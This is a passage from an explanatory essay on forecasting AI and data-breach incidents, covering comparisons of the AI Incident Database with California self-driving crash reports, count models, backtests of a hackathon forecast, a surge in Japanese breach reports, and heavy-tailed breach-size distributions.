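A single correction factor for a whole AI database would be wrong because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, databases built on news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms.

### Testing the AI record against self-driving car collisions

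Self-driving cars are a rare case in which AI incident records can be compared with mandatory reports. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to test how much can be learned about the risk from the AI Incident Database.

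The study used 75 incidents from the database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, and 793 collision reports from the DMV. It compared the two series from January 2019 onwards. The study gives the length of this period as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74. The highest monthly count was four incidents in the database and 22 collisions in the DMV reports.

The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Shifting the database by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to 0.199. No shift of up to six months made it statistically significant, so late reports don't explain the mismatch.

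Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month in both series to one of six phases, which they adapted from public health. Examples are "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The phase depends on how high the month's count is relative to the average and whether counts are rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

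κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That figure somewhat understates the agreement between the database and the DMV series. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which puts those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series was never in that phase, so those months could not have matched. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, which is still poor agreement, though better than the roughly eight matches expected by chance.

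The two records also cover different events, so differences in definition explain part of the mismatch. The database's 75 incidents include crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

Press coverage accounts for another part. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average level of risk for self-driving cars was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the media attention. A forecaster who used only the database would have missed the drop in collisions.

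### What the mileage adds

The DMV filings also supply a denominator. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database has 39 incidents from the same period:

39 incidents ÷ 23.4 million miles = 1.67 incidents per million miles

The number of incidents per month was flat over these four years, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would roughly halve it over the period. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents depends on how much the cars drive and that the cars are not becoming more dangerous.

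The data are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. The p-value of the decline is 0.274, so even if the rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong more than a quarter of the time. With 39 incidents over 48 months, only a very large change could be distinguished from chance. The numerator and denominator also don't match, because all the miles were driven in California but some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

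### What expert reading adds

Because the statistics did so poorly, Abraham and colleagues also tried reading the incident reports. They did this themselves, without a separate panel of experts. They set aside the Tesla crashes and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so incidents would mostly follow the number of miles driven.

Three incidents stood out as signs of a change: the first collision of a Waymo car in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that showed the company was expanding, and the Cruise pedestrian case in October 2023. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts reading the incidents find boundaries that the statistics miss. An algorithm placed breaks in the DMV collisions at December 2021 and August 2023, fairly close to the two Cruise dates.

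This result is promising, but the test was easy because the readers knew the industry's history and had analysed the DMV data in the same study. A harder test would give other experts only the database and have them date the changes before seeing any collision reports. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that the method found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. It can therefore be used to estimate exposure when nobody publishes the number of miles driven.

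### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

The second case that Abraham and colleagues studied covers 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody reports how many deepfakes people make, so they used GitHub stars as a substitute. GitHub is a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months, since tools become obsolete.

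The first correction was for late reports. Since 2021, the median delay between a deepfake incident and its first report has been one day and the average 17 days. For self-driving cars, the average was 170 days. A single delay correction for the whole database would therefore overcorrect the deepfake counts and undercorrect the self-driving car counts. Anyone forecasting the database's own count should also measure the delay until an editor adds the incident, which can be years when editors work through old stories.

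The model for the expected number of incidents in a month is, in outline,

log(expected incidents) = time trend + effect of media attention + log(exposure)

The measure of media attention is the relative volume of Google searches for "deepfake". An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 88 per cent more incidents, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The exposure term has a fixed weight, so the model assumes that twice as many stars mean twice as many incidents.

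Abraham and colleagues then found a break in the gap between actual and expected incidents in March 2022, after which the gap stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. The raw counts didn't surge until 2023. Varying the half-life of the stars moved the main break to dates between September 2021 and February 2022 but never eliminated it.

These checks make it more likely that something changed around that time. They can't show that stars are a good measure of use, because every version relies on stars. A programmer may star a tool without ever running it, and a fraudster who uses a commercial voice-cloning service adds nothing to the star count.

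The choice of denominator matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average, because the number of stars had grown so much. With a constant denominator, the rate for those months would have been the highest in the series. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or the number of stars just grew faster than the number of incidents.

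### Who holds the denominators for chatbots and agents

For chatbots and agents, better denominators exist, but mostly in company logs.

| System | Useful denominator | Who has it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Autonomous miles | Operators | Annual filings in California |
| Deepfakes | Fakes made | Online services for their own users; nobody for tools that run on a home computer | Signs of interest, such as GitHub stars |
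| Chatbots | Conversations on the relevant subject | Developers | Occasional company statements |
| Agents | Hours worked or actions taken | Model providers and the companies that deploy agents | Spending and survey figures |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI developers disclose, found that the subjects they are most opaque about include the use and impact of their models after release.

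The total number of conversations would often be too broad a denominator anyway. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues needed the number of conversations in which American users seek support with suicidal thoughts. Only the developers could count those, and they would have to classify private conversations to do so. OpenAI could give its estimate of users in a possible mental health crisis as a rate because it knows how many users it has, whereas outsiders who collect news stories have only the number of reported cases.

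Records of agent failures have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public disclosures, so its counts depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplies the largest block of records. Vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in the registry, which could make them look less safe than vendors that publish nothing.

Choosing a unit is also harder for agents than for cars. A mile is a fixed length, but tasks are getting longer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If the tasks people actually assign grew at the same pace, they would be eight times as long after a year, and a constant rate of incidents per hour would look like an eightfold increase per task.

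Trout and colleagues advise insurers to partner with model providers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. Three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so a few agreements could cover most of the market. The usage figures might not become public, however.

In the meantime, the available proxies for use can mislead. According to Trout and colleagues, business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. The AI Incident Database grew by 55 per cent. Together, these figures suggest that incidents per dollar fell by over 60 per cent. But about a quarter of the database's incidents up to autumn 2025 were deepfakes, many of them made by people who are not business customers. Spending also changes with prices.

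Mengesha and colleagues sensibly rank the options. The best is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. The next is a combination of partial sources. For example, census data and surveys about scams could together give the number of people exposed to voice-cloning fraud. Failing that, experts can estimate a range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should give no estimate.

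Calculating the rate with two different denominators also helps. If the rate rises with one and falls with the other, as it might for deepfakes in 2025, the forecaster can still predict how many incidents the database will record but should not claim that the technology is becoming safer or less safe.

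## Forecasting how many incidents will be recorded

A forecast of next year's recorded count needs a range as well as a central figure. The width of the range should depend on how much counts vary when the risk stays the same.

### The Poisson model

The simplest assumption is that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate. Their number in a given period then follows a *Poisson distribution*. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

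P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

If incidents average two a month, 13.5 per cent of months will have none and about 5 per cent will have five or more, so one bad month is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If a city expects 60 robot collisions next year, the standard deviation is √60 ≈ 7.7, and the count has about a 90% chance of falling between 47 and 73.

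*Poisson regression* adds a trend:

log(λ_t) = a + b × t

Each year's expected count is then e^b times the previous year's, which means constant percentage growth.

### Why counts vary more than that

Real rates go up and down. Suppose the robots have 5 collisions a month in mild weather and 15 in icy weather, and half the months are icy. The mean is 10, but the variance is larger than 10 because the rate itself varies:

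variance of the count = mean rate + variance of the rate = 10 + 25 = 35

If the rate varies according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, the counts follow a *negative binomial distribution*. Its variance is

μ + μ² ÷ α

where μ is the mean and a smaller α means a more variable rate. The second term matters most for large counts. With μ = 400 and α = 25, the standard deviation is 82, compared with 20 under the Poisson model.

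In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested both distributions on the Data Breach Chronology as of September 2015. They used the 2,253 of its 4,571 breaches that were listed with a number of records. On most days nobody disclosed a breach, and days with more than two were rare. The Poisson distribution fitted the daily counts very badly (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰), while the negative binomial fitted well (p = 0.99).

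They then modelled negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, separately from malicious ones, such as hacking. The last two rows of the table follow from their estimates and the variance formula above.

| | Negligent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches per day | 0.364 | 0.200 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.343 to 0.388 | 0.191 to 0.216 |
| α | 0.944 | 1.897 |
| Variance ÷ mean | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| Expected per year | 133 | 73 |

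To look for a trend, Edwards and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the daily breach rate as a curve over time, with a penalty for each extra term. The best model for both kinds of breach was a constant rate, which gives a forecast of about 206 breaches of known size in every later year. Avanzi and colleagues' delay-corrected counts were also fairly stable until they jumped in early 2020, so a constant-rate forecast made in 2015 might have stayed accurate for about four years.

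Edwards and colleagues suggest that disclosures depend on the day of the week, which can explain some of the overdispersion. If nobody disclosed breaches at weekends, that alone would account for over a third of the extra variance in negligent breaches. Their other explanation, that different types of breach might each occur at a different but constant rate, doesn't work. Independent Poisson counts with constant rates add up to another Poisson count, however much the rates differ. Overdispersion requires the total rate to change over time, or breaches to arrive in clusters.

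### From daily counts to annual forecasts

The security company Symantec reported that the number of breaches rose by 62 per cent between 2012 and 2013. Edwards and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of annual totals from their model, which has no trend, and report that a 62 per cent rise appeared in 14.0 per cent of year-to-year changes. They conclude that such jumps may be natural variation.

The warning is sensible, but the 14 per cent is hard to reconcile with the daily estimates. If each day is an independent draw, the annual total has a mean of 206 and a standard deviation of about 16, or 8 per cent. A 62 per cent rise would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 year-to-year changes, and in less than 1 per cent even for malicious breaches alone. To produce 14 per cent, annual totals would have to vary by about 30 per cent around their mean.

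Daily overdispersion mostly averages out over a year, since every year has about the same number of weekends. An annual forecast needs to allow for rates that stay high or low for months, and only monthly, quarterly or annual counts can show how large those swings are.

The AI Incident Database shows such swings. Its editors added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 and 108 from November to January, going by the incident numbers in Atherton's roundups. The gap in the numbering implies 109 from February to April 2026, and Atherton counts 148 from May to July. These four quarterly counts have a mean of 116.5 and a variance of 454, almost four times the mean. If incidents were added at a constant Poisson rate, the variance would be that large relative to the mean less than 1 per cent of the time. Part of the excess may be growth, and part comes from editors' choices about what to look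 for, such as the older stories from Kosovo.

A forecaster will rarely detect overdispersion in counts of rare events, even if it exists. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches of 500,000 records or more fitted a Poisson distribution, but they note that events this rare may make it hard to tell a Poisson from a negative binomial distribution. If there are perhaps three serious AI incidents a year, a forecaster should therefore not take a good Poisson fit as evidence that the rate is steady.

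### A forecast for the AI Incident Database

In November 2025 a team at a forecasting hackathon built a model of the AI Incident Database's annual counts. It works as follows:

1. Match each incident to its label in a risk classification from MIT, and count incidents per year.
2. Fit a Poisson regression to the annual totals. The slope can change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster, and recent years get more weight.
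3. Remove any dips from the fitted curve, so that the forecast total never falls.
4. Split each year's total among seven risk domains with a second regression, which gives extra weight to domains that have recently surged.
5. For the current year, scale up the count so far according to how much of the total earlier years had by the same month.
6. Simulate many possible futures with different parameters and overdispersed growth. The middle 90 per cent of the results is the prediction interval.

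For the backtest, the team fitted the model only to data from before each test year. They compared its forecasts with a simple baseline, the average of the last three years scaled up by recent growth.

| Year | Model | Baseline | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | within about 3 of the recorded total | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 128 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 160 | 215 |

From 2022 to 2024, the model's average error was 15.7 incidents and the baseline's was 26.4. The model did better overall only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, with an average error of about 12 incidents against the model's 18. The model's forecasts were too low in all three years.

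Its median forecasts are 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026, 628 for 2027, 907 for 2028, 1,318 for 2029 and 1,902 for 2030, which is growth of about 44 or 45 per cent a year. Malicious use accounts for the most incidents, rising from 83 in 2024 to 691 in 2030.

The 90 per cent interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500. The team calls this a six- to elevenfold increase over 2025, but their starting point of 215 is the recorded total for 2024. The increase from their own median for 2025 is roughly four- to eightfold.

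The interval also looks too narrow. Growth of 34.5 per cent a year from 302 incidents would give about 1,330 in 2030, and growth of 54.5 per cent would give about 2,660, so an error of ten percentage points in the growth rate in either direction would cover almost the whole interval. Forecasts normally become less certain the further they look ahead, but the interval for 2030 is only 0.66 times as wide as its median, while the average interval in the one-year-ahead backtest had a relative width of 1.68.

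### Two totals for 2024

The hackathon data have 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI gives 233 from the same database. Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years, but this can't explain the gap, because the larger figure is older. It appeared in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, months before the hackathon.

The more likely cause is the match with the MIT labels, which a language model assigns to the database's incidents, according to MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. If 18 incidents from 2024 had no label when the team downloaded the data, the matching step would have dropped them. The hackathon write-up doesn't confirm this, but the team's code is public, so somebody could check.

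Stanford HAI gives 362 incidents for 2025, 20 per cent above the model's median of 302. If the labelled data again contained 92 per cent of incidents, the comparable figure would be about 334, or 11 per cent above the median. Either way, the forecast was too low for a fourth time, even though most of the year was already over. The adjustment for a partly complete year may have caused the error. The team had never tested it, because they switched it off in the backtest.

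### The 2026 forecast so far

There is no final count for 2026 yet, but incident numbers allow a rough estimate. The highest number on the AI Incident Database's home page rose from 1361 at the start of February to 1828 in mid-November, an increase of 467. If January and the rest of the year match recent rates, the database should add nearly 600 incidents in 2026.

Some of those additions are incidents from earlier years. The count of incidents dated 2026 would equal the forecast of 438 if about a quarter of the year's additions were older cases, which is possible given how many old stories the editors have been adding. But the editors will also keep adding incidents from 2026 in 2027 and later, so 438 looks more likely to be too low than too high.

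The opposite risk is that a forecast extrapolated from early growth will be too high if growth slows, even if the number of incidents is still rising quickly. Another AI record, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It has 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Between 2023 and 2025 the count grew fourfold a year on average, which would imply 320 in 2026. At the pace so far, the 2026 count will reach about 200 by the end of the year. Late reports will add to that, but probably not another 120.

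### Three hits out of three

The hackathon team chose the width of its 90 per cent intervals using the same three years it tested them on. At one setting, the interval for 2023 missed the recorded total, so the team widened the intervals until they contained all three totals. The team calls the intervals well calibrated, but this test can't show that, because any interval will contain a known total if it is widened enough.

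Three hits would be weak evidence even if the team had fixed the width in advance. If the intervals really contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time, the probability of three hits is

0.9³ = 0.73

If they contain it only 70 per cent of the time, the probability is

0.7³ = 0.34

Three hits are only about twice as likely with good intervals as with poor ones. Rejecting 70 per cent coverage at the usual 5 per cent level would require nine hits in a row (0.7⁹ = 0.04), which would take nine years with annual forecasts.

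Another weakness is that the team's simulations don't allow the total number of incidents to fall. They also don't allow the count in any risk domain to fall, although two of the seven counts did fall between 2023 and 2024. Privacy and security went from 14 incidents to 12, and socioeconomic and environmental harms went from 5 to 4.

Breach totals can fall much further. JIPDEC's *Results of Incident Reports on the Handling of Personal Information, Fiscal 2024* (2025) covers companies that hold a Japanese privacy certificate. Their unauthorised-access incidents fell from 670 to 346 in one year. In the earlier year, an attack on one shared system affected many of the companies. Excluding that case, the two years' totals were about equal. A model that could not predict declines would have forecast at least 670 incidents for the second year.

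### Cyentia's backtests

Published backtests of breach forecasts are also rare. One exception is *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* by Cyentia, a cybersecurity research firm that forecasts how likely an organisation is to have a security incident in the coming year. Cyentia refitted its model to data ending in June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023, and compared each forecast with the incidents that followed.

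All three outcomes fell within the forecasts' confidence intervals. The 2021 forecast was the best. The 2022 forecast predicted an increase but underestimated it. The 2023 forecast reflected the faster growth but may have missed the start of a flattening.

Three hits are no stronger evidence here than in the hackathon, and Cyentia doesn't give the width of its intervals in numbers. It is more useful to know that both models did worst when growth sped up or slowed down, as one would expect of any method that extrapolates from recent years. Cyentia has also committed to publishing regular backtests, including those with poor results, so its record should eventually be long enough to judge.

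### A break in the Japanese record

Sometimes the rate changes so much that past variation doesn't help predict future counts. Statisticians call this a *structural break*. Japanese companies must report data breaches to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. From April to 16 October 2026, the Commission received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The monthly figures come from the Commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorised Access* (2026).

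| Month in 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| October, first 16 days | 830 |

A forecaster who tested the April to June figures for overdispersion would have found none, because their variance is slightly below their mean. The figures average 5.65 reports a day, which gives a forecast of 90 for 16 days and a 90 per cent Poisson interval of about 75 to 106. The actual number was more than nine times the forecast, or 78 standard deviations above it.

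More recent data would have helped, but not enough.

| Basis for the forecast | Forecast for 1–16 October | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April–June average | 90 | 9.2 |
| September's daily rate | 162 | 5.1 |
| September's rate, plus the same growth again | 215 | 3.9 |

A negative binomial distribution wouldn't have fixed the spring forecast either. With α = 1, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, which is far more overdispersion than the spring data suggest. Even then, the probability of 830 or more reports would be only about 1 in 9,000.

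*Double Trouble* attributes many of the breaches to attackers who use AI tools to find weaknesses, and says that an attack on one cloud provider can affect many companies. The number of reports may still exceed the number of attacks. The Commission notes that a supplier and its client may both report the same event, that companies report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and that its figures are preliminary. The alert it issued to businesses on 7 October 2026, in response to large breaches, may also have prompted some reports.

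Double reporting could become a much bigger problem. According to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), an attack on the information service KARTE on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that single attack would add more reports than the regulator received in the previous six and a half months.

Comparing each month's count with the spring forecast would have given some warning. The spring rate implies 175 reports in a 31-day month, with a 90 per cent Poisson interval whose upper limit is about 197. July exceeded that limit with 212 reports, and August and September exceeded it by more. By the end of August, the forecaster would have known that the spring model no longer worked, but not that reports were about to quintuple.

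### How an AI record could break

A change in disclosure could make AI incident counts jump just as suddenly. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that there have been at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other developers. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, so it could more than double in size if developers published the details and editors listed even a tenth of the cases separately. If the editors grouped them all under one incident number, the count would barely change.

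The number of recorded incidents could also fall suddenly. The hackathon team notes that one person compiled about half of the reports in the database. If that person left, the count might drop sharply even if AI caused as much harm as before. Past data on incidents would not reveal that risk.

### Running a backtest

A useful backtest has to recreate what the forecaster would have known at the time. This is possible for the AI Incident Database because weekly snapshots go back to March 2021. The procedure below would also work for a breach register.

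1. **Define the target.** It should include a cut-off date, after which additions to the record no longer count.
2. **Use old snapshots.** To test a forecast for 2024, fit the model to the database as it looked at the end of 2023. Today's copy includes incidents from 2023 that nobody had added by then.
3. **Repeat with later starting dates.** Quarterly forecasts give twelve tests in three years where annual forecasts give three, although neighbouring quarters are not fully independent.
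4. **Include every step.** If the real forecast will correct for late reports or an incomplete year, the backtest should do so too.
5. **Compare with simple baselines.** Two good ones are last year's count and last year's count with the same percentage growth again. A complicated model that can't beat both isn't worth using.
6. **Set the interval width on the early tests and judge it on the later ones.** The forecaster shouldn't adjust anything after seeing the later results.
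7. **Record the direction of each miss.** Repeated misses on the same side suggest that the model has the trend wrong.

Counting hits alone would reward very wide intervals. The *interval score* avoids this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For a 90 per cent interval,

score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 149, an interval from 100 to 140 scores 40 + 20 × 9 = 220, and an interval from 80 to 180 scores 100. An interval from 0 to 1,000 also contains the outcome but scores 1,000.

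### Reporting the interval

With only a few tests, the forecaster can base the interval on the size of past errors. In the hackathon backtest, the recorded totals were 7.7, 24.2 and 5.4 per cent above the forecasts. The typical error, calculated as a root mean square, is 15 per cent. For a 90 per cent interval, one would normally multiply this by 1.645, but with just three errors the appropriate multiplier is 2.35, from Student's t-distribution. That gives 35 per cent on either side. For the 2026 forecast,

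438 ± 35% = about 280 to 590

This assumes that the forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low. The errors so far have all been underestimates, which is a reason to move the whole range upwards. The same calculation shouldn't be used for 2030, because nobody has tested a five-year forecast.

The range also covers only ordinary variation, so the forecaster should state the chance of a structural break separately. The eight-state breach record of Avanzi and colleagues contains one clear jump in ten years, which suggests a starting estimate of about 10 per cent a year. The chance is probably higher for AI incidents, since reporting laws, disclosure by developers and the database's small staff could all change soon. A complete forecast for 2026 might read: "About 440 incidents, with a 90 per cent range of 280 to 590 if the database keeps its current scope and staff, and at least a one-in-ten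 chance of a change that makes this range useless."

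## Forecasting how large the worst incidents will be

A forecast of 440 incidents doesn't distinguish a year of minor failures from a year with one disaster. The few largest data breaches matter more than the number of breaches. In the dataset used in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, breaches of more than 50,000 records accounted for less than 10 per cent of events but over 99 per cent of the records exposed.

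### Two curves for breach sizes

Breach sizes have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few very large breaches account for much of the total, so one new breach can change the average greatly. Adding one person to a group of 1,000 barely changes the average height, because nobody is 100 times as tall as anybody else, but breach sizes can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

One curve with this property is the *log-normal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Edwards and colleagues fitted it to malicious breaches. The mean of the logarithm is 8.052, so the median breach exposes e^8.052 = 3,141 records. They give the spread as a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 0.093, so the standard deviation is 1 ÷ √0.093 = 3.28. Each standard deviation multiplies the size by e^3.28, or about 27, so about two thirds of malicious breaches should expose between 120 and 83,000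 records. The mean size is about 680,000 records, over 200 times the median, because rare, very large breaches raise it.

The other curve is the *Pareto distribution*, or power law. Above a threshold u, the chance that a breach exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (x ÷ u)^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. With α = 0.37, a tenfold increase in size makes a breach only 2.3 times rarer. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean, so the average of the data keeps growing as more breaches arrive. Real breaches can't be infinitely large, so Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette used a *truncated* Pareto distribution, which stops at a maximum m:

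P(X > x) = [(x ÷ u)^(−α) − (m ÷ u)^(−α)] ÷ [1 − (m ÷ u)^(−α)]

For 2015 they estimated an exponent of 0.37 and a maximum of about 200 million records. The chance that a breach of more than 50,000 records exceeds 10 million is then

[200^(−0.37) − 4,000^(−0.37)] ÷ [1 − 4,000^(−0.37)] = (0.141 − 0.046) ÷ 0.954 = 0.10

Organisations worldwide had about 76 breaches above the threshold each year, so seven or eight a year should exceed 10 million records.

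The data rarely show which curve is right. In a 2019 study, Wheatley and colleagues fitted log-normal and Pareto curves to the 167 American hacks since 2014 that exposed more than 25,000 records. The log-normal and the truncated Pareto fitted equally well, and only the Pareto without a maximum was significantly worse. Curves that agree over the range of past breaches can still give different chances for larger ones.

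### The forecast of September 2015

Edwards and colleagues used their model to forecast the largest American breaches from 15 September 2015 onward. They chose 80 million records as one of the breach sizes to forecast because the health insurer Anthem had lost that many earlier that year.

| Breach of at least | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million records | 53.6% | 88.9% |
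| 80 million records | 9.77% | 25.7% |
| 130 million records | 5.82% | 16.2% |

Anyone can check these figures from the published parameters. The logarithm of 80 million is 18.2, which is (18.2 − 8.052) ÷ 3.28 = 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve puts about 0.001 of its area beyond that point. With 0.200 malicious breaches a day, or 73 a year, the expected number is

73 × 0.001 = 0.07 a year

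so the chance of at least one is about 7 per cent. The published table describes its figures as covering malicious breaches, but they appear to include negligent ones as well. Adding these raises the result to 9 per cent, and the same sum comes within about one percentage point of every one-year chance in the table.

The model already showed signs of underestimating how many large breaches there would be. Its parameters imply that about 48 of the malicious breaches in the data would have exposed 500,000 records or more, but Edwards and colleagues counted 93. Most breaches are small, so the small ones largely determine the fit. A forecaster interested in the largest breaches should compare expected and actual counts at several high thresholds, or fit the tail separately.

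Edwards and colleagues also backtested the model by fitting it to data up to September 2014 and simulating the following year. The actual number of exposed records fell within the 95 per cent interval. But that year included both the Anthem breach and the exposure of 37 million accounts at the dating site Ashley Madison, and only 1.08 per cent of simulations produced two breaches of those sizes.

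### What happened by September 2018

At least two American companies announced breaches of more than 80 million records in the three years after the forecast.

| Announced | Company | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | Yahoo | At least 500 million accounts |
| 14 December 2016 | Yahoo, a separate breach | More than 1 billion accounts, raised to 3 billion in October 2017 |
| 7 September 2017 | Equifax, a credit-reporting company | 143 million people, raised to 145.5 million in October 2017 |

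The Yahoo thefts happened in 2013 and 2014, but the Data Breach Chronology at the time dated breaches by when they became public. Whether Yahoo counts also depends on the definition, since the Chronology gave record counts only for breaches of sensitive information. Equifax lost Social Security numbers, so it counts under any definition.

One such breach doesn't refute a forecast of 25.7 per cent, because events with that probability happen about one time in four. Two are harder to explain, because a 25.7 per cent chance of at least one breach in three years corresponds to an average of 0.30 breaches over that period, and the chance of two or more is then under 4 per cent.

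The truncated Pareto model, a rival to the forecast, puts 2 per cent of large breaches above 80 million records. With about 50 large American breaches a year, that implies about three breaches of that size in three years, if American breaches have the same size distribution as foreign ones. The model gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one and a 79 per cent chance of at least two. The evidence favours the Pareto model over the forecast by a factor of less than four if only Equifax counts, and by a factor of over 20 if Yahoo is included.

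But the Yahoo breaches also exceeded the rival model's maximum. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette had expected their limit of 200 million to grow to about 300 million in five years, but the first breach Yahoo announced, within eighteen months of the end of their data, was already larger than that. They had warned that the limit might not hold, noting that Facebook already had data on 1.4 billion users. So one model underestimated how often giant breaches happen, while the other estimated their frequency better but ruled out the largest ones.

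### Whether breaches were getting bigger

The two groups also disagreed about the trend. Edwards and colleagues found no growth in breach sizes over ten years and attributed reports of growth to heavy tails. Symantec had reported a 493 per cent rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013. Much of that rise came from one breach, at the data company Court Ventures, whose estimated size was later revised from 200 million records to 3.1 million. The corrected rise was 282 per cent, and a model with no trend produced a rise that large in 17.6 per cent of year-to-year changes.

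Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found that the tail of the breach-size distribution had become heavier, as its exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. With the 2007 exponent and the same maximum breach size, 4 per cent of large breaches would exceed 10 million records, compared with 10 per cent in 2015.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each model could detect. Edwards and colleagues allowed the centre of the distribution to move over time but kept its spread constant. If the largest breaches grow while the typical breach stays the same, such a model may find no trend. They also found no trend when they tested breaches of 500,000 records or more separately, but that test included only 93 malicious breaches. The other study covered breaches worldwide, and those outside the United States were larger on average and becoming more common, which may explain some of its trend.

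In 2019 Wheatley and colleagues returned to the question with American data up to September 2017 and separated the breaches by cause. Lost devices, accidental disclosures and insider thefts showed no clear trend in size, but hacks did, with their exponent falling from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. Hacks of more than 10,000 records became 8 per cent more frequent each year, and hacks of more than a million records became 19 per cent more frequent.

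This largely settles the dispute for that period by showing that hacks got worse while other breaches didn't. Forecasters of AI incidents should expect the same problem. If deepfake scams grow in size while chatbot errors don't, a single curve fitted to both may hide the growth.

### A forecast for the second half of 2018

Wheatley and colleagues then forecast the total number of records that hackers would take from American organisations in the last six months of 2018. They combined a count model with a Pareto distribution that had an exponent of 0.35 and a maximum of 10 billion records.

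| | Records, in billions |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.6 |
| Exceeded with 10% probability | 5.4 |
| Exceeded with 5% probability | 7.8 |

The upper end was extraordinary, since a total of 7.8 billion would have about doubled all the records hacked since 2005.

The paper's abstract and main text both describe the total as close to the median, but the main text gives a figure of about 4.5 billion, which is nine times the median and not far below the model's 90th percentile. The description would fit if the figure should read 0.45 billion. Either total is compatible with the forecast, so a single outcome is a weak test of such a wide distribution. The total was also provisional, because late reports were still arriving.

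They compared the forecast with the same calculation for early 2013 and concluded that the risk had grown about tenfold. Some of the growth in the mean comes from the assumed maximum, which they set at 1 billion records for 2013 and 10 billion for 2018. That change alone multiplies the mean by about four. The median depends much less on the maximum, and it still rose sevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.5 billion records.

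### Extrapolating past the largest event

Insurers need to know about events larger than any on record. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) estimated how often cyber incidents that hit many companies at once could cause extreme losses. Their list of catastrophes included only four incidents from 2020 to 2024, too few to fit a curve, so they had a language model search insurance claims for smaller incidents with at least two victims, and found over 150.

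The claims didn't show the full economic loss, because insurers pay nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit. Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims instead, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. All four catastrophes ranked among the ten largest incidents by this measure, though one came seventh. A power law was a plausible fit, and incidents became five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size.

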